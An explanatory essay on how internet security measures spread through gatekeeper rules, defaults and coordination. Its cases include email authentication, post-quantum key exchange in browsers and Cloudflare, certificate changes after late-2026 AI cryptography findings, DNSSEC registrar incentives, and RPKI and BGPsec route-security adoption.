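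Mail providers have a similar motive. Spam and forged messages make an inbox less useful, and dmarcian, another email-security vendor, says this is why Google and Yahoo acted. Authentication also makes filtering easier. Kumaran says the earlier Gmail rule helped Google block billions of malicious messages more precisely.

These motives also help to explain why the rules did not require a DMARC policy stricter than "none". Identifying the sender helps Gmail filter mail even under that policy. A policy of "reject" mostly adds protection for the sender's name and for people who use other mail providers, and requiring it would have caused more legitimate mail to bounce. A firm that controls access tends to require what it needs itself, which may be less than the public needs.

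The companies with the most power over frontier laboratories may have weaker reasons to use it. Cloud providers could refuse to rent computing power to a laboratory that skipped a safety test, but the largest earn a great deal from these laboratories, and some own shares in them or develop competing models. A provider that refused would lose revenue, while most of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe would go to others.

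Rivals can reduce the risk of losing users by acting together. Firefox and Chrome both began to warn about HTTP login pages in early 2017, so users annoyed by the warnings in one browser would have seen them in the other too. Yahoo joined Google on the email rules, which made it harder for bulk senders to use one provider as leverage against the other. Google acted first in October 2026, when Chrome began asking users' permission by default before opening HTTP sites, and said it hoped other browsers would follow. It had little to lose by acting alone, because by then so few people would see a warning in any given week.

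## Defaults: the spread of post-quantum encryption

Chrome's warnings and the bulk-sender rules still left website owners and senders with a decision. A default, which is what happens when the user or operator does nothing, can spread a technique among people who never think about it. Post-quantum encryption has spread mostly this way. In September 2026, roughly 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, which delivers and protects other organisations' websites, used a post-quantum key exchange, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026).

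Few people would have chosen post-quantum encryption for themselves, because it protects against quantum computers powerful enough to break current encryption, which nobody has built yet, and web pages look the same with or without it.

### Why key exchange is at risk

Before a browser and a website can encrypt their traffic, they have to agree on a secret key over a connection that anyone may be recording. Quantum computers threaten this step, but pose little threat to the encryption that follows.

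A small example shows how they do this. Suppose everyone knows the numbers 3 and 17. The browser picks a secret number, 4, raises 3 to that power, divides by 17 and sends the remainder, 13. The website does the same with 7 and sends 11. The browser then raises 11 to the power of 4, the website raises 13 to the power of 7, and after dividing by 17 both have a remainder of 4, which becomes their key. An eavesdropper has seen 13 and 11 but doesn't know which powers produced them. Anyone can find the powers by trial and error here, but with numbers hundreds of digits long, an ordinary computer would need far too much time.

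X25519, which secured almost all web traffic in 2024, uses points on a curve instead of powers, but it also relies on a calculation that is easy to do and hard to reverse. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a method that a large quantum computer could use to reverse it.

Today's quantum computers are much too small and error-prone for this, but estimates of the size of machine required are falling. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) describes a June 2025 paper by Craig Gidney that cut the estimate for breaking RSA-2048, another widely used system with the same weakness, from about 20 million quantum bits to under one million. In a 2024 survey, well over half of the experts put the chance of someone breaking RSA-2048 within 15 years at roughly even or higher.

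Attackers can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once quantum computers are powerful enough, so medical records or state secrets sent today may already be at risk.

### What the hybrid exchange does

The replacement, X25519MLKEM768, runs two key exchanges and combines the results into one key. One is the old X25519, and the other is ML-KEM-768, from a standard that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in August 2024. In ML-KEM, the browser sends a public key, the website uses it to encrypt a random secret, and only the browser can decrypt the result. To recover the secret, an eavesdropper would have to solve a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe is hard even for quantum computers.

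An attacker has to break both exchanges to learn the key, so adding ML-KEM shouldn't make a connection weaker, even if the new mathematics or code turns out to have a flaw. Researchers did find flaws in the code of many implementations of an earlier version of ML-KEM, including Cloudflare's, which leaked information through the time their calculations took. The leak did not affect the way web encryption used them.

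If either side doesn't support the hybrid, the connection falls back to X25519 alone. It still works, but it gains no protection until both sides have switched. Under the threshold model, this should have caused a bootstrapping problem, because the first website to adopt the hybrid would have had no browsers to use it with.

### How few people had to decide

Cloudflare switched the new exchange on for nearly all of its customers' websites in October 2022, when hardly any visitors' browsers could use it. Google did the same for most of its own servers in 2023. Browser makers then turned it on in their browsers.

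| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2016 | Chrome runs a first experiment with post-quantum key exchange |
| June 2018 | Google and Cloudflare begin a larger joint experiment |
| October 2022 | Cloudflare turns it on for its customers' websites |
| November 2023 | Chrome turns it on for 10% of desktop users |
| March 2024 | Chrome turns it on by default on desktop |
| November 2024 | Chrome on Android and Firefox on desktop follow |
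| April 2025 | OpenSSL, a library that many servers use for encryption, turns it on by default |
| October 2025 | Apple begins turning it on with its new operating systems |

In early 2024, more than a year after Cloudflare enabled post-quantum key exchange on its side, only 1.8% of the software connecting to it supported the exchange. By the last week of October 2025, the exchange protected most of the human traffic reaching Cloudflare. That share had passed 65% by April 2026, according to Cloudflare (2026).

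This is close to an experiment on defaults. Website owners had the new key exchange throughout, so they can't have caused the rise. Users had no price cut, penalty or warning to prompt them to switch. The main change was to browsers' default settings. When someone with an iPhone opens a page on a Cloudflare site, only Apple's and Cloudflare's decisions determine whether the connection uses post-quantum encryption, and each decision also covers millions of other people.

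These few decisions also avoided the bootstrapping problem. Cloudflare could accept a small overhead before there was any benefit, knowing that a handful of browser makers could add support at the other end of nearly every connection. Thousands of separate website owners would have had much less reason to go first.

### Larger messages and old equipment

The rollout might have happened years earlier if the new messages had been smaller. With X25519, the two sides exchange 64 bytes in total. Adding ML-KEM-768 makes the browser send about 1,200 more bytes and the server about 1,100 more. Chrome's developers found that this slowed connection setup by about 4%. The slowdown matters most on slow mobile networks, which helps explain why the Android rollout came eight months after the desktop one.

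A more serious problem emerged in the 2018 experiment, when a small but significant fraction of users could not connect at all. The browser's opening message had almost always fit in a single network packet. The standard allowed longer messages, but they were so rare that the makers of some firewalls and load balancers (devices that spread traffic across servers) had assumed they would never arrive. The experiment's longer messages broke those products.

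Such faults are harder to deal with when a feature is on by default. Someone who turns on an experimental feature and loses a connection can guess the cause and turn it off, but someone who never chose the feature just finds that a website has stopped working, and may well blame the website. So Google tested on small shares of traffic, contacted the vendors whose products failed, and waited for fixes. It moved from 10% of desktop users to all of them only once the failures seemed rare enough. Cloudflare thinks Chrome would probably have rolled out the exchange five years sooner without these compatibility problems.

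Five years is a long delay for faults in equipment that belonged to neither the browser maker nor the website.

### Servers that customers run

When someone opens a page on a Cloudflare site, the browser connects to Cloudflare, and Cloudflare often makes a second connection to the "origin", the server where the customer keeps the site. Cloudflare controls only one end of that second connection.

Origin servers have adopted post-quantum encryption far more slowly. When Cloudflare began offering post-quantum connections to origins in 2023, 0.5% of them supported the hybrid exchange. The share barely changed in 2024, then reached 3.7% in October 2025 and about 15% in September 2026. GeekRadar warns against subtracting 15% from 70% to find how many visits lose protection halfway, because the 70% counts requests and the 15% counts servers, regardless of their traffic. Support was more common among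 popular sites. Jan Schaumann's scan of the top 100,000 domains in September 2025 found it on 39%, up from 28% six months earlier.

The comparison between browsers and origins isn't a clean test of defaults, because origins run a much wider range of software, some of it very old, and would probably have upgraded more slowly anyway. But defaults also seem to explain much of the recent growth at origins. That growth picked up in 2025 as software makers added support. OpenSSL turned on post-quantum key exchange by default that April, so an operator who installs a routine update may get it without having heard of it.

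Cloudflare had to be careful even with connections it started itself. It can send the large post-quantum key immediately, which is fast, or offer to use one and send it only if the server requests it, which adds a round trip. The slow method worked with all origin servers. The fast one would have broken 0.05% of connections, which Cloudflare considered too many for a default. It used the slow method for customers on its ordinary plans and let large enterprise customers opt in.

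Cloudflare found a way to avoid this choice in September 2026. Its *Automatic Key Exchange* describes a system that works out what each origin supports and picks the best method. Previously, a customer who preferred post-quantum connections had to change a setting, and could easily get it wrong. The system covers 45 billion connections a day, but it still can't help an origin that doesn't use TLS 1.3, the latest version of the web's encryption protocol, or whose software lacks the new exchange.

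Cloudflare had the same difficulty internally. In 2023 it asked every engineering team to stop work, list the connections their products made, and upgrade them. This took more effort than any other part of its post-quantum programme, even though many teams found that software updates had already upgraded their connections. Post-quantum encryption also came late to company networks that link offices through IPsec. Cloudflare made it generally available for these networks only in 2026, after confirming that it worked with equipment from Cisco and Fortinet.

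### Certificates

The new key exchange keeps traffic secret, but connections rely on certificates to prove who is at the other end, and a quantum computer could forge the digital signatures on those certificates. An attacker can't use a forged signature to get into a past connection, so replacing certificates has seemed less urgent than replacing key exchange.

Switching to post-quantum certificates is much harder than switching the key exchange, and no single firm can do all the work for the others. In October 2025, when most human web traffic already used post-quantum key exchange, not one public website used a post-quantum certificate. Certificate authorities first need new signing hardware, which auditors have to check. The CA/Browser Forum, where authorities and browser makers agree on rules, must approve the new algorithms, and browsers have to accept them. Website owners then have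 to install a second certificate and keep the old one for as long as some visitors have older browsers.

Size is a bigger obstacle for signatures than it was for key exchange. A first visit to a site can involve five signatures and two public keys. Using ML-DSA, the main post-quantum signature standard, for all of these would add about 15 kilobytes, nearly five times the size of the set of certificates a site typically sends today. Cloudflare estimated that even 9 extra kilobytes would slow the start of a connection by about 15%, and Chrome's developers had set a limit of 10%. Some devices also fail when a set of certificates exceeds 10 kilobytes. Amazon researchers objected that the delay would hardly matter on connections carrying hundreds of kilobytes, but Cloudflare found that only 15.5% of the browser-like connections it measured carried more than 100 kilobytes.

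Engineers responded by redesigning the certificate so that it could become a default. With Merkle Tree Certificates, an authority groups many certificates into one structure and signs that structure, so each site can send a short proof that its certificate belongs to the group. The proof is under 800 bytes and replaces every signature except the one the website makes for each new connection. Cloudflare expected most websites to leave post-quantum certificates off unless they performed nearly as well as ordinary ones, and said Merkle Tree Certificates might even be faster.

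Adoption still depends on several parties. In *Building a post-quantum certificate authority with Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), Cloudflare announced that it would become a certificate authority to issue these certificates at scale. In the spring of 2026, it aimed to offer them to visitors by mid-2027, according to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline*. Cloudflare already supports post-quantum certificates for its connections to origin servers, but customers have to set them up themselves, as Valenta and Guthrie explain in *Post-quantum authentication to origins is now supported*.

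### The warnings of December 2026

Discoveries by AI have recently made the switch more urgent. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published an attack on lattice problems that unreleased models had found and that would need a quantum computer to run. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, concluded that the attack needs vastly more computation against ML-KEM and ML-DSA than earlier attacks, which were already far from practical. The new attack matters mainly because it suggests that larger versions of these systems would add less security than people had assumed, and because others may improve it. The group recommended continuing the switch and using hybrids.

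Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director warned that AI companies had told them of discoveries "that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a joint statement, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and other large technology companies backed the call to upgrade encryption systems (Chan, 2026, *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*).

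Because of the timing, some assumed that the agencies meant the lattice attack. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that on 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption protecting the internet, and that these did not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies have not named the affected systems. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains cryptographic software for the Go programming language, interpreted the NSA's list of algorithms to look for as a warning about 256-bit elliptic curves.

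X25519 also uses a curve of about that size. If Valsorda is right and the weakness extends to X25519, researchers will have cast doubt on the mathematics behind both halves of the hybrid exchange in the same week, though nobody has reported a practical attack on either. Users whose browsers had switched by default would be better protected than everyone else, even though nobody had this threat in mind when Chrome turned the exchange on.

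### Chrome's deadline for certificate authorities

Google acted on the warning within a day. According to its *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), it plans for Chrome to stop trusting certificate authorities' keys that use P-256, a popular 256-bit curve for signatures, from 15 March 2027. Visitors to a site whose certificate depends on such a key will see a full-page warning. Google describes this as a stopgap until Merkle Tree Certificates arrive, which it expects very early in 2027.

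Chrome gave just over three months' notice, whereas it took years to put HTTP sites behind a permission prompt. It can move this fast because so few organisations have to act. Hurst, the founder of Google's own certificate authority, counted 340 affected authority certificates in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (2026), belonging to eight of the 43 owners that Chrome trusts. About 23% of unexpired website certificates depend on them (Google puts it at 25%), and three of the eight owners account for nearly all of these website certificates.

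Nearly all the affected certificates will expire before the deadline. If the authorities switch to other keys in time, most websites will get acceptable certificates at their next automatic renewal without their owners noticing. Eight authorities therefore have to meet a gatekeeper's condition, while nearly everyone else gets the change by default. Automated renewal, which Let's Encrypt promoted to save labour, makes this possible.

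Google's certificate authority has the most to change, because it issued about two-thirds of the affected certificates. It had chosen P-256 because the signatures are smaller and faster to check than those of larger curves, and because people expected a quantum computer to break the larger curves at about the same time as P-256. Let's Encrypt already uses a larger curve, so it doesn't need to change.

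### Where government deadlines begin

Some organisations must now adopt post-quantum encryption. According to Matishak and Martin, an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 requires federal agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange by 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by 2031, and to finish the whole migration by 2035. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) instead describes the order as moving the final federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. New purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027.

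The agencies are legally required to comply, but for a company that sells to them, the requirement works more like a condition set by a demanding customer. The company may well put the same encryption in the products it sells to everyone else.

The order came eight months after most of Cloudflare's human traffic had switched, so it didn't cause the switch. Earlier government plans may have encouraged it. The NSA published guidelines in 2022 with deadlines between 2030 and 2033, and NIST ran the competition that produced ML-KEM. But no law required Chrome to turn on the exchange in March 2024. The order will probably matter more for systems that browser updates can't reach, such as old equipment and internal networks.

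Companies have also set their own deadlines. Google aims to finish in 2029. Cloudflare had the same target until 3 December 2026, when it moved the date to 2027, citing research accelerated by AI (Cloudflare, 2026).

### Opting in to two-step verification

Google tried both approaches with login security. Two-step verification requires a second proof of identity after the password, such as a code or a tap on a phone. Google began offering it to all users in 2011. In January 2018, Grzegorz Milka, a Google engineer, told a security conference that fewer than 10% of active Google accounts used it. The share on Twitter was lower, at 2.3% of active accounts in the second half of 2020.

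In 2021 Google began to enrol people automatically, and by February 2022 it had enrolled more than 150 million. Google had put the number of Gmail users at 1.5 billion in 2018. If Google had about that many accounts, automatic enrolment added roughly a tenth of them in under a year, about the same share as had opted in over seven years.

Google also said that hijackings of the newly enrolled accounts had fallen by half. That figure may not apply to other accounts, because Google started with people who had already given it a suitable way to confirm their identity. Enrolling people without one might have locked them out of their email.

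### When one party cannot decide alone

Google's caution points to the main limit on defaults, which work only where one party can switch a technique on without breaking anything for others. Browser makers could do this with the new key exchange because a connection falls back to the old one when the other end isn't ready, though they still had to wait for other companies to fix their equipment. Cloudflare can prepare its side of the connection to a customer's origin server, but it can't update the server itself. A browser maker that required post-quantum signatures on certificates today would cut its users off from nearly every website.

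The party that controls the default also has to want the change. A default is just as effective at keeping a weak setting in place, as the many DMARC records with a policy of "none" suggest.

An AI laboratory is in a similar position to Cloudflare when its models run on its own computers. It could turn on a monitor for dangerous behaviour for all its customers at once, without asking them. But if the monitor wrongly blocked one request in 2,000, it would disrupt customers who had never chosen it, and some of them might move to a rival. The laboratory cannot turn on a monitor for its competitors' models, or for models it has released for others to run.

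## Coordination among many parties: domain names and routing

Post-quantum encryption spread because a few companies could each switch it on for millions of users, whereas signed domain names and secure routing need work from thousands of registrars, hosting companies and networks. Secure routing has still spread much further than signed domain names. By July 2026, address holders had published signed authorisations for 67% of the address blocks in use on the internet, according to Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes, But Four Attack Classes Slip Right Past It*, which cites counts by the network operator Hurricane Electric. Only about 7% of domain names had working signatures in 2025.

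### Who has to act for DNSSEC

Six kinds of organisation share the work of DNSSEC, and several of them get little in return.

| Party | What it has to do | What it pays | What it gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root operators | Sign the root and occasionally replace its key | Careful, closely watched procedures | Little directly, but it is part of their job |
| Registry (runs .com or .nl) | Sign its own zone and accept key details for each domain | Software and support | A better reputation for its names |
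| Registrar (sells the name) | Pass the key details to the registry | Staff time, and blame for mistakes | Almost nothing, unless customers ask or the registry pays |
| DNS operator (hosts the domain's records) | Sign the records and replace keys | Software, and the risk of outages | A feature it can advertise |
| Domain owner | Ask for signing, and sometimes carry key details from one company to another | Time, sometimes a fee, and the risk of going offline | Protection for visitors whose resolver checks signatures |
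| Resolver operator | Check signatures | Complaints when someone else's signed domain breaks | Protection for its users, on signed names only |

Signing is widespread at the top of the domain name hierarchy. Verisign's *2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* describes a smooth replacement of the root's main key, due to finish in October 2026. In 2023, APNIC Labs found that 92% of top-level zones, such as .com and .nl, were signed, but only 4.3% of the names under .com and 5.3% of those under .net were.

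Checking signatures depends mostly on internet providers. APNIC (2025) found that some had been checking for more than a decade and others were just starting, while a few, including Altibox in Norway and Telkom in South Africa, were turning checks off. When a domain's owner breaks its signatures by mistake, customers of a provider that checks can't reach the site, but customers of a rival that doesn't check still can.

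A signature helps only when somebody checks it, so the share of lookups that are both signed and checked matters more than either share alone. TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026) reports that 10.4% of lookups reaching Cloudflare's public resolver in September 2026 were for signed domains. Only 0.54% counted as validated end to end, a stricter measure that also depends on whether the user's device or local server asks for DNSSEC data.

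### Trying to buy a signed domain

Chung, van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues (*Understanding the Role of Registrars in DNSSEC Deployment*, 2017) investigated why so few owners sign their domains by buying domains and trying to set up DNSSEC as ordinary customers. They began with the 20 most popular registrars, which hosted about half of all .com, .net and .org names. DNSSEC is easiest when the registrar also hosts the domain's records, because it can itself create the signatures and send the key details to the registry. Only three of the 20 registrars offered DNSSEC for domains they hosted.

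OVH offered DNSSEC free to customers who asked for it, and 25.9% of its domains had it at the end of 2016. GoDaddy charged $35 a year, and its share was 0.02%. NameCheap turned DNSSEC on by default for only some of its plans, and its share was 0.59%. These companies have different customers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of price. Still, customers' preferences alone can't easily explain a more than thousandfold gap between OVH and GoDaddy.

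GoDaddy hosted 37.7 million of the 141.6 million names under .com, .net and .org. It could have signed more than a quarter of these names with DNSSEC by changing one default. A few large firms could therefore have spread DNSSEC widely, but they had little reason to do so.

Owners who hosted their own records had to give the registrar the details of their domain's key. Eleven of the 20 registrars accepted these details, but only two of the eleven checked that they matched the key. One registrar took the details over live chat, and its agent put the researchers' record on a stranger's domain. Experts make such mistakes too. In 2010 the Internet Society was about to hold a press conference on signing its own domain, isoc.org, when one of Chung's co-authors noticed that the record was wrong. Someone had typed it in from dictation over the phone.

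Hosting a domain's records with a company other than the registrar adds another handover. Cloudflare signed domains on request, but owners then had to copy the key details to their registrar. Of the 29,537 Cloudflare domains with DNSSEC keys, 39% had no matching record at the registry, so ordinary resolvers could not verify their signatures even though the owners had switched DNSSEC on.

### Discounts in the Netherlands and Sweden

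At the end of 2016, 51.6% of .nl domains and 46.7% of .se domains had DNSSEC keys, compared with 0.7% of .com domains. The Dutch registry gave registrars a discount of €0.28 a year for each correctly signed domain, which would save a registrar with 100,000 such domains €28,000 a year. The Swedish registry had offered 10 kronor, or about $1.10, per domain.

Both registries tested every signed domain daily, and registrars with many faulty ones could lose future discounts. They therefore had to keep DNSSEC working.

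The Dutch and Swedish registries differ from .com's in other ways, so the national figures alone are weak evidence that discounts increase adoption. Better evidence comes from registrars that treated national and .com domains differently. KPN, a Dutch company, completed DNSSEC by default only for .nl, and Loopia, a Swedish one, only for .se. For .com domains, both created keys and signatures but never sent the key details to the registry. Chung and colleagues then asked each company to send the details for a test domain whose records the researchers hosted elsewhere, and both did so. The companies could therefore complete the process, but they did it routinely only where they could get a discount. However, they sold .com names through a partner, so automating the last step may have cost them more for .com.

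In March 2015 another Dutch registrar, PCExtreme, raised the share of its .com, .net and .org domains with working DNSSEC from 0.44% to 98.3% in ten days, although those registries offered no discount. The discount on .nl domains may have helped to pay for the signing system, after which signing more domains cost very little.

The Czech registry offered free training and joint marketing as well as larger rebates, and 17% of .cz domains were signed by 2011, according to CircleID's *DNSSEC Update from ICANN 42 in Dakar* (2011).

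### Outages, and what HTTPS already covers

Signing a domain creates a new way for it to go offline. If the key details held at the registry stop matching the domain's key, perhaps after a botched key change, resolvers that check signatures reject genuine answers as forgeries. The domain's website and email then become unreachable for everyone using those resolvers. Fixing the record may not help immediately, because resolvers keep the faulty copy until it expires.

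Automation could remove much of this risk, as it did for certificates. The company hosting the domain publishes the new key details alongside the domain's other records and signs them with the old key. The registry then collects them, so nobody has to copy anything. APNIC reports that registries in Switzerland, Sweden, the Czech Republic and several other countries already do this. Under new guidelines, registries should refuse any update that would break the domain, and let changed records expire after 5 to 15 minutes for the first few days so that owners can quickly undo a mistake. But .com, with 159 million names, can't use the system until ICANN approves it.

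DNSSEC mistakes now have more serious consequences. According to Realtime Register, DigiCert, a large certificate authority, has refused since 3 March 2026 to issue certificates for domains with DNSSEC errors, a check that owners who never signed their domains can't fail.

Domain owners also have less reason to adopt DNSSEC because nearly all page loads in Chrome now use HTTPS, which already protects against most of the danger that DNSSEC would prevent on the web. An attacker who forges the DNS answer for a bank still can't present a valid certificate for the bank's name, so the browser shows a warning.

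HTTPS does leave gaps. Certificate authorities rely on DNS when they check who controls a domain, so an attacker who feeds false DNS records to an authority's resolver may get a genuine certificate. Email servers also depend on DNS and often check certificates less strictly than browsers do. But a shop owner deciding whether to sign a domain is unlikely to worry much about either problem, and may well worry about the shop going offline.

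### How a route hijack works

HTTPS is a poorer substitute for secure routing. If a false announcement diverts a website's traffic, encryption may stop the hijacker from reading it, but visitors still can't reach the site.

*The Transition to BGP Security* (Goldberg, 2013) gives an example from March 2013. Spamhaus, which publishes lists of spam sources, had a name server at 204.16.254.40, inside a block of 256 addresses. Cyberbunker, a hosting company, announced a smaller block that included this address. Routers choose the smallest block that contains the destination address, so networks that accepted the announcement sent the name server's traffic to Cyberbunker.

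An RPKI authorisation names the network that may announce an address block and sets the smallest piece of the block that the network may announce separately. If one had covered Spamhaus's block, any network that filtered out invalid announcements would have dropped Cyberbunker's.

RPKI needs only two kinds of party to act. Address holders publish authorisations, which they can often do through the website of the regional registry that allocated the addresses, and networks filter routes against them. But neither step achieves anything without the other.

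### How large carriers began to filter

Tier 1 carriers could do the most to solve this problem. They are so well connected that they don't have to pay anyone to carry their traffic, and many smaller networks learn routes from them. When a Tier 1 carrier drops a false route, it may also protect hundreds of other networks.

In February 2019, AT&T announced in *AT&T/as7018 now drops invalid prefixes from peers* (Borkenhagen, 2019) that it was dropping all invalid routes from other networks with which it exchanged traffic as an equal. Borkenhagen estimated that this affected about 5,000 address blocks, but roughly half of them lay inside larger blocks that AT&T still accepted, so traffic to those should still have got through.

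AT&T still accepted invalid routes from its own customers, but warned them that "fewer and fewer networks" would accept them. A carrier that rejects a customer's invalid route risks cutting off someone who pays it. Zayo, another large carrier, also started with its peers. It began rejecting their invalid routes in 2022, but didn't reject those from customers until April 2024, according to *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory, 2024). The 2022 change made little difference because nearly all of Zayo's large peers were already filtering out invalid routes. After the 2024 change, only one of the largest carriers was still passing them on.

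Madory measured the effect by counting how many monitoring points around the internet received each invalid route. The average fell from 82.5 at the start of 2022 to 62.5 in April 2024, a drop of 24%. The set of invalid routes changed over that time, which makes the comparison noisy, but test routes that researchers had deliberately made invalid also reached fewer monitoring points.

Filtering had also become common enough for an attacker to exploit. In January 2024 someone used the leaked password "ripeadmin" to log in to the registry account of Orange España, a Spanish telecoms company. The attacker changed the company's authorisations so that many of its genuine routes became invalid. Other networks dropped them, and at one point one of the routes was visible from fewer than 20% of monitoring points.

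### Cloud companies and MANRS

Google and Microsoft exchange traffic directly with thousands of networks, so they could press many of them at once. *Expanding our commitment to secure Internet routing* (Koley and Hansen, 2020) reports that Google had registered over 99% of its own routes by November 2020. Google had also been contacting other networks about routing records that looked wrong, and was about to show each network the RPKI status of its routes on a website for partners. Microsoft had signed all its routes and offered partners a similar website. Its policy for connecting with other networks also included a commitment to filter by mid-2021. These steps gave other networks advance warning and a list of what to fix, much as Gmail later gave bulk senders.

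Both companies had a direct interest in secure routing, because their customers can't use a cloud service they can't reach. Shaikh (2025) describes cases in which traffic was redirected because Google accepted a wrong routing announcement from a network it didn't filter. But Google couldn't force the big carriers to act. At a Federal Communications Commission (FCC) workshop, Google (2023) was still asking for steps to encourage the remaining big carriers to filter.

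Many operators also joined MANRS (Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security), an industry programme whose members promise to follow basic practices. It grew from 13 network operators in 2014 to more than 1,300 participants in June 2026, although monthly growth has flattened, according to the Internet Society's *Highlights from the First MANRS Community Meeting of 2026* (2026). The organisers set a minimum standard because they want many networks to meet it. They also run the MANRS Observatory, a website that tracks how well members comply.

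Joining MANRS has not always led to RPKI adoption. China Telecom joined in late 2020, and no Chinese carrier has been involved in a major routing leak since, according to Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*. Yet on 1 April 2026, China Telecom's main network had only four entries in RPKI. Membership may have improved the company's other safeguards, but it evidently didn't lead it to sign most of its routes.

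### Signing and filtering in 2026

The networks that carry the most traffic were among the first to publish authorisations. By Madory's count, authorisations covered just over half of routes but 70% of traffic in May 2024.

Filtering is much harder to measure, because a network can look protected when only its carrier is filtering. *RoVista+* (Chung, 2026) describes a way to tell the difference. The researchers run their own small network and control the records that other networks use to check it. They give one checking server a record that makes their real announcement look invalid, give everyone else the correct record, and watch which networks can no longer reach them. If a network always loses contact at the same moment as its carrier, the carrier is probably filtering for it. Networks with their own filters update on different schedules, so they lose contact at different times.

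Of the 21,827 networks in the study, 2,942 (13%) had protection and 1,127 (5%) filtered for themselves. Chung also reports that about 74% of the 5,000 largest networks filter for themselves. That figure is probably a share of the protected networks among them, since 74% of all 5,000 would be 3,700, over three times the 1,127 found in the whole study. Another measurement, cited by Ipregistry, put full protection at a similar 12.3% of networks and found that 36.2% don't check routes at all.

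Filtering can have a large effect despite these low figures, because nearly all the biggest carriers do it. Invalid routes now rarely reach more than a third of the internet, according to Kentik.

Small networks have good reasons to delay filtering routes. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) lists fears of losing traffic, old systems for setting up customers, and the risk of blocking legitimate routes. The Internet Society's *Demystifying RPKI-Invalid Prefixes* attributes more than 96% of invalid address blocks to misconfigurations, so a filter mostly catches honest mistakes. Filtering usually does limited damage, though. CableLabs reports that 3.1% of invalid blocks became unreachable from at least one monitoring point. Small networks can also free-ride, since a carrier's filter protects them even if they have none.

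Legal terms have also slowed adoption. Networks that want to use authorisations from ARIN, the North American address registry, must accept a long agreement that shields ARIN from lawsuits. According to Madory, some refuse, which probably explains why filters stop slightly fewer of the false routes to addresses that ARIN manages.

### A plan to start with ten networks

RPKI checks only the network listed as a route's origin, so a hijacker can get past it by falsely claiming a connection to the rightful network. BGPsec is designed to prevent this by having every network along the route sign the announcement before passing it on. But the protection is lost if even one network along the route hasn't adopted BGPsec, as EveryWAN explains, and nobody has deployed BGPsec in practice.

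*Let the Market Drive Deployment* (Gill, Schapira and Goldberg, 2011), published before the BGPsec standard was finished, proposed a way to get networks that didn't care about security to adopt path security. Internet providers earn money by carrying traffic, so the plan was to send more traffic to the ones that adopted it.

The proposal had three parts. Networks that adopted the protocol would prefer a fully signed route only when choosing between otherwise equally good routes. Providers would give a simpler version to customers that have no customer networks of their own, such as banks and universities. These customers, which make up 85% of all networks, would sign their own announcements without checking anyone else's. Finally, governments or industry groups would persuade a few well-connected networks to adopt the protocol first.

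In one example from the simulations, two smaller providers offer Sprint, a large carrier, equally good routes to the same customer. Sprint initially uses provider A. Provider B then adopts path security and upgrades the customer, which makes B's route fully signed, so Sprint switches to B. Provider A loses enough traffic from decisions like this that it later adopts path security too.

In the model, a provider adopts if doing so would increase its customer traffic by more than a set fraction, θ, which represents the cost. If u is its current traffic and u′ is what it expects after adopting, the condition is

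u′ > (1 + θ)u.

Gill and colleagues simulated this on a map of about 36,000 networks. They chose five large carriers and five content companies, including Google and Facebook, as the first adopters and set θ at 5%. By the end, 85% of networks had adopted, and 65% of routes were fully signed.

Provider A's traffic rose to more than 125% of its starting level after it adopted, then fell back to roughly where it started as rivals caught up. Providers that never adopted ended up with 13% less traffic on average. Most providers therefore adopted to win customers from rivals or to avoid losing their own, although the industry as a whole gained no traffic.

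The plan worked much less well when adoption was expensive. With θ at 50%, only 53% of networks adopted, even when the 200 best-connected networks went first. Nearly all of the adopters were customers using the simpler version. About a fifth of providers never adopted at any cost tested, because they didn't have to compete for traffic. In some versions of the model, providers could gain by switching path security off again.

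Randy Bush, a veteran network engineer, objected to the model's assumption that providers prefer routes through paying customers. Bush (2011), in *Do Not Complicate Routing Security with Voodoo Economics*, pointed out that several of the largest carriers had preferred routes through their peers for decades. Goldberg (2011) replied on the same mailing list that wide adoption was the paper's starting goal and the question was which strategy would best achieve it. That is a fair defence of the question, but the 85% figure still depends on the assumptions. The simulations are better evidence that a few large networks could start a cascade than that they would have done so.

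### Little protection along the way

Two of the three researchers later found a more serious problem. In *BGP Security in Partial Deployment*, Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira (2013) studied how much BGPsec would add to RPKI while many networks still lacked BGPsec. In slides for the IETF, the internet's main standards body, they concluded that it would offer "only meager benefits over RPKI" unless operators prioritized security when choosing routes.

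Suppose a network has a fully signed route to a bank, and a hijacker offers it a shorter, unsigned false route. The network keeps the signed route if it puts security first, but if it uses security only to break ties, it picks the shorter route and sends its traffic to the hijacker, even though both the network and the bank have adopted BGPsec. The network can't refuse unsigned routes, for the same reason that Bob couldn't refuse unsigned email.

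Most operators were unwilling to put security first. Lychev and colleagues cite a survey of 100 operators in which 10% would rank it first, ahead of cost and route length. Another 20% would rank it second, and 41% would rank it third, using it only to break ties.

The 2011 plan relied on security as a tie-breaker between routes because this required little of operators. The 2013 results suggest that adoption under this rule would have added little protection until nearly everyone had joined. Ranking security higher would protect early adopters better, but it would also send traffic over longer or more expensive routes, which makes it harder to persuade operators to adopt.

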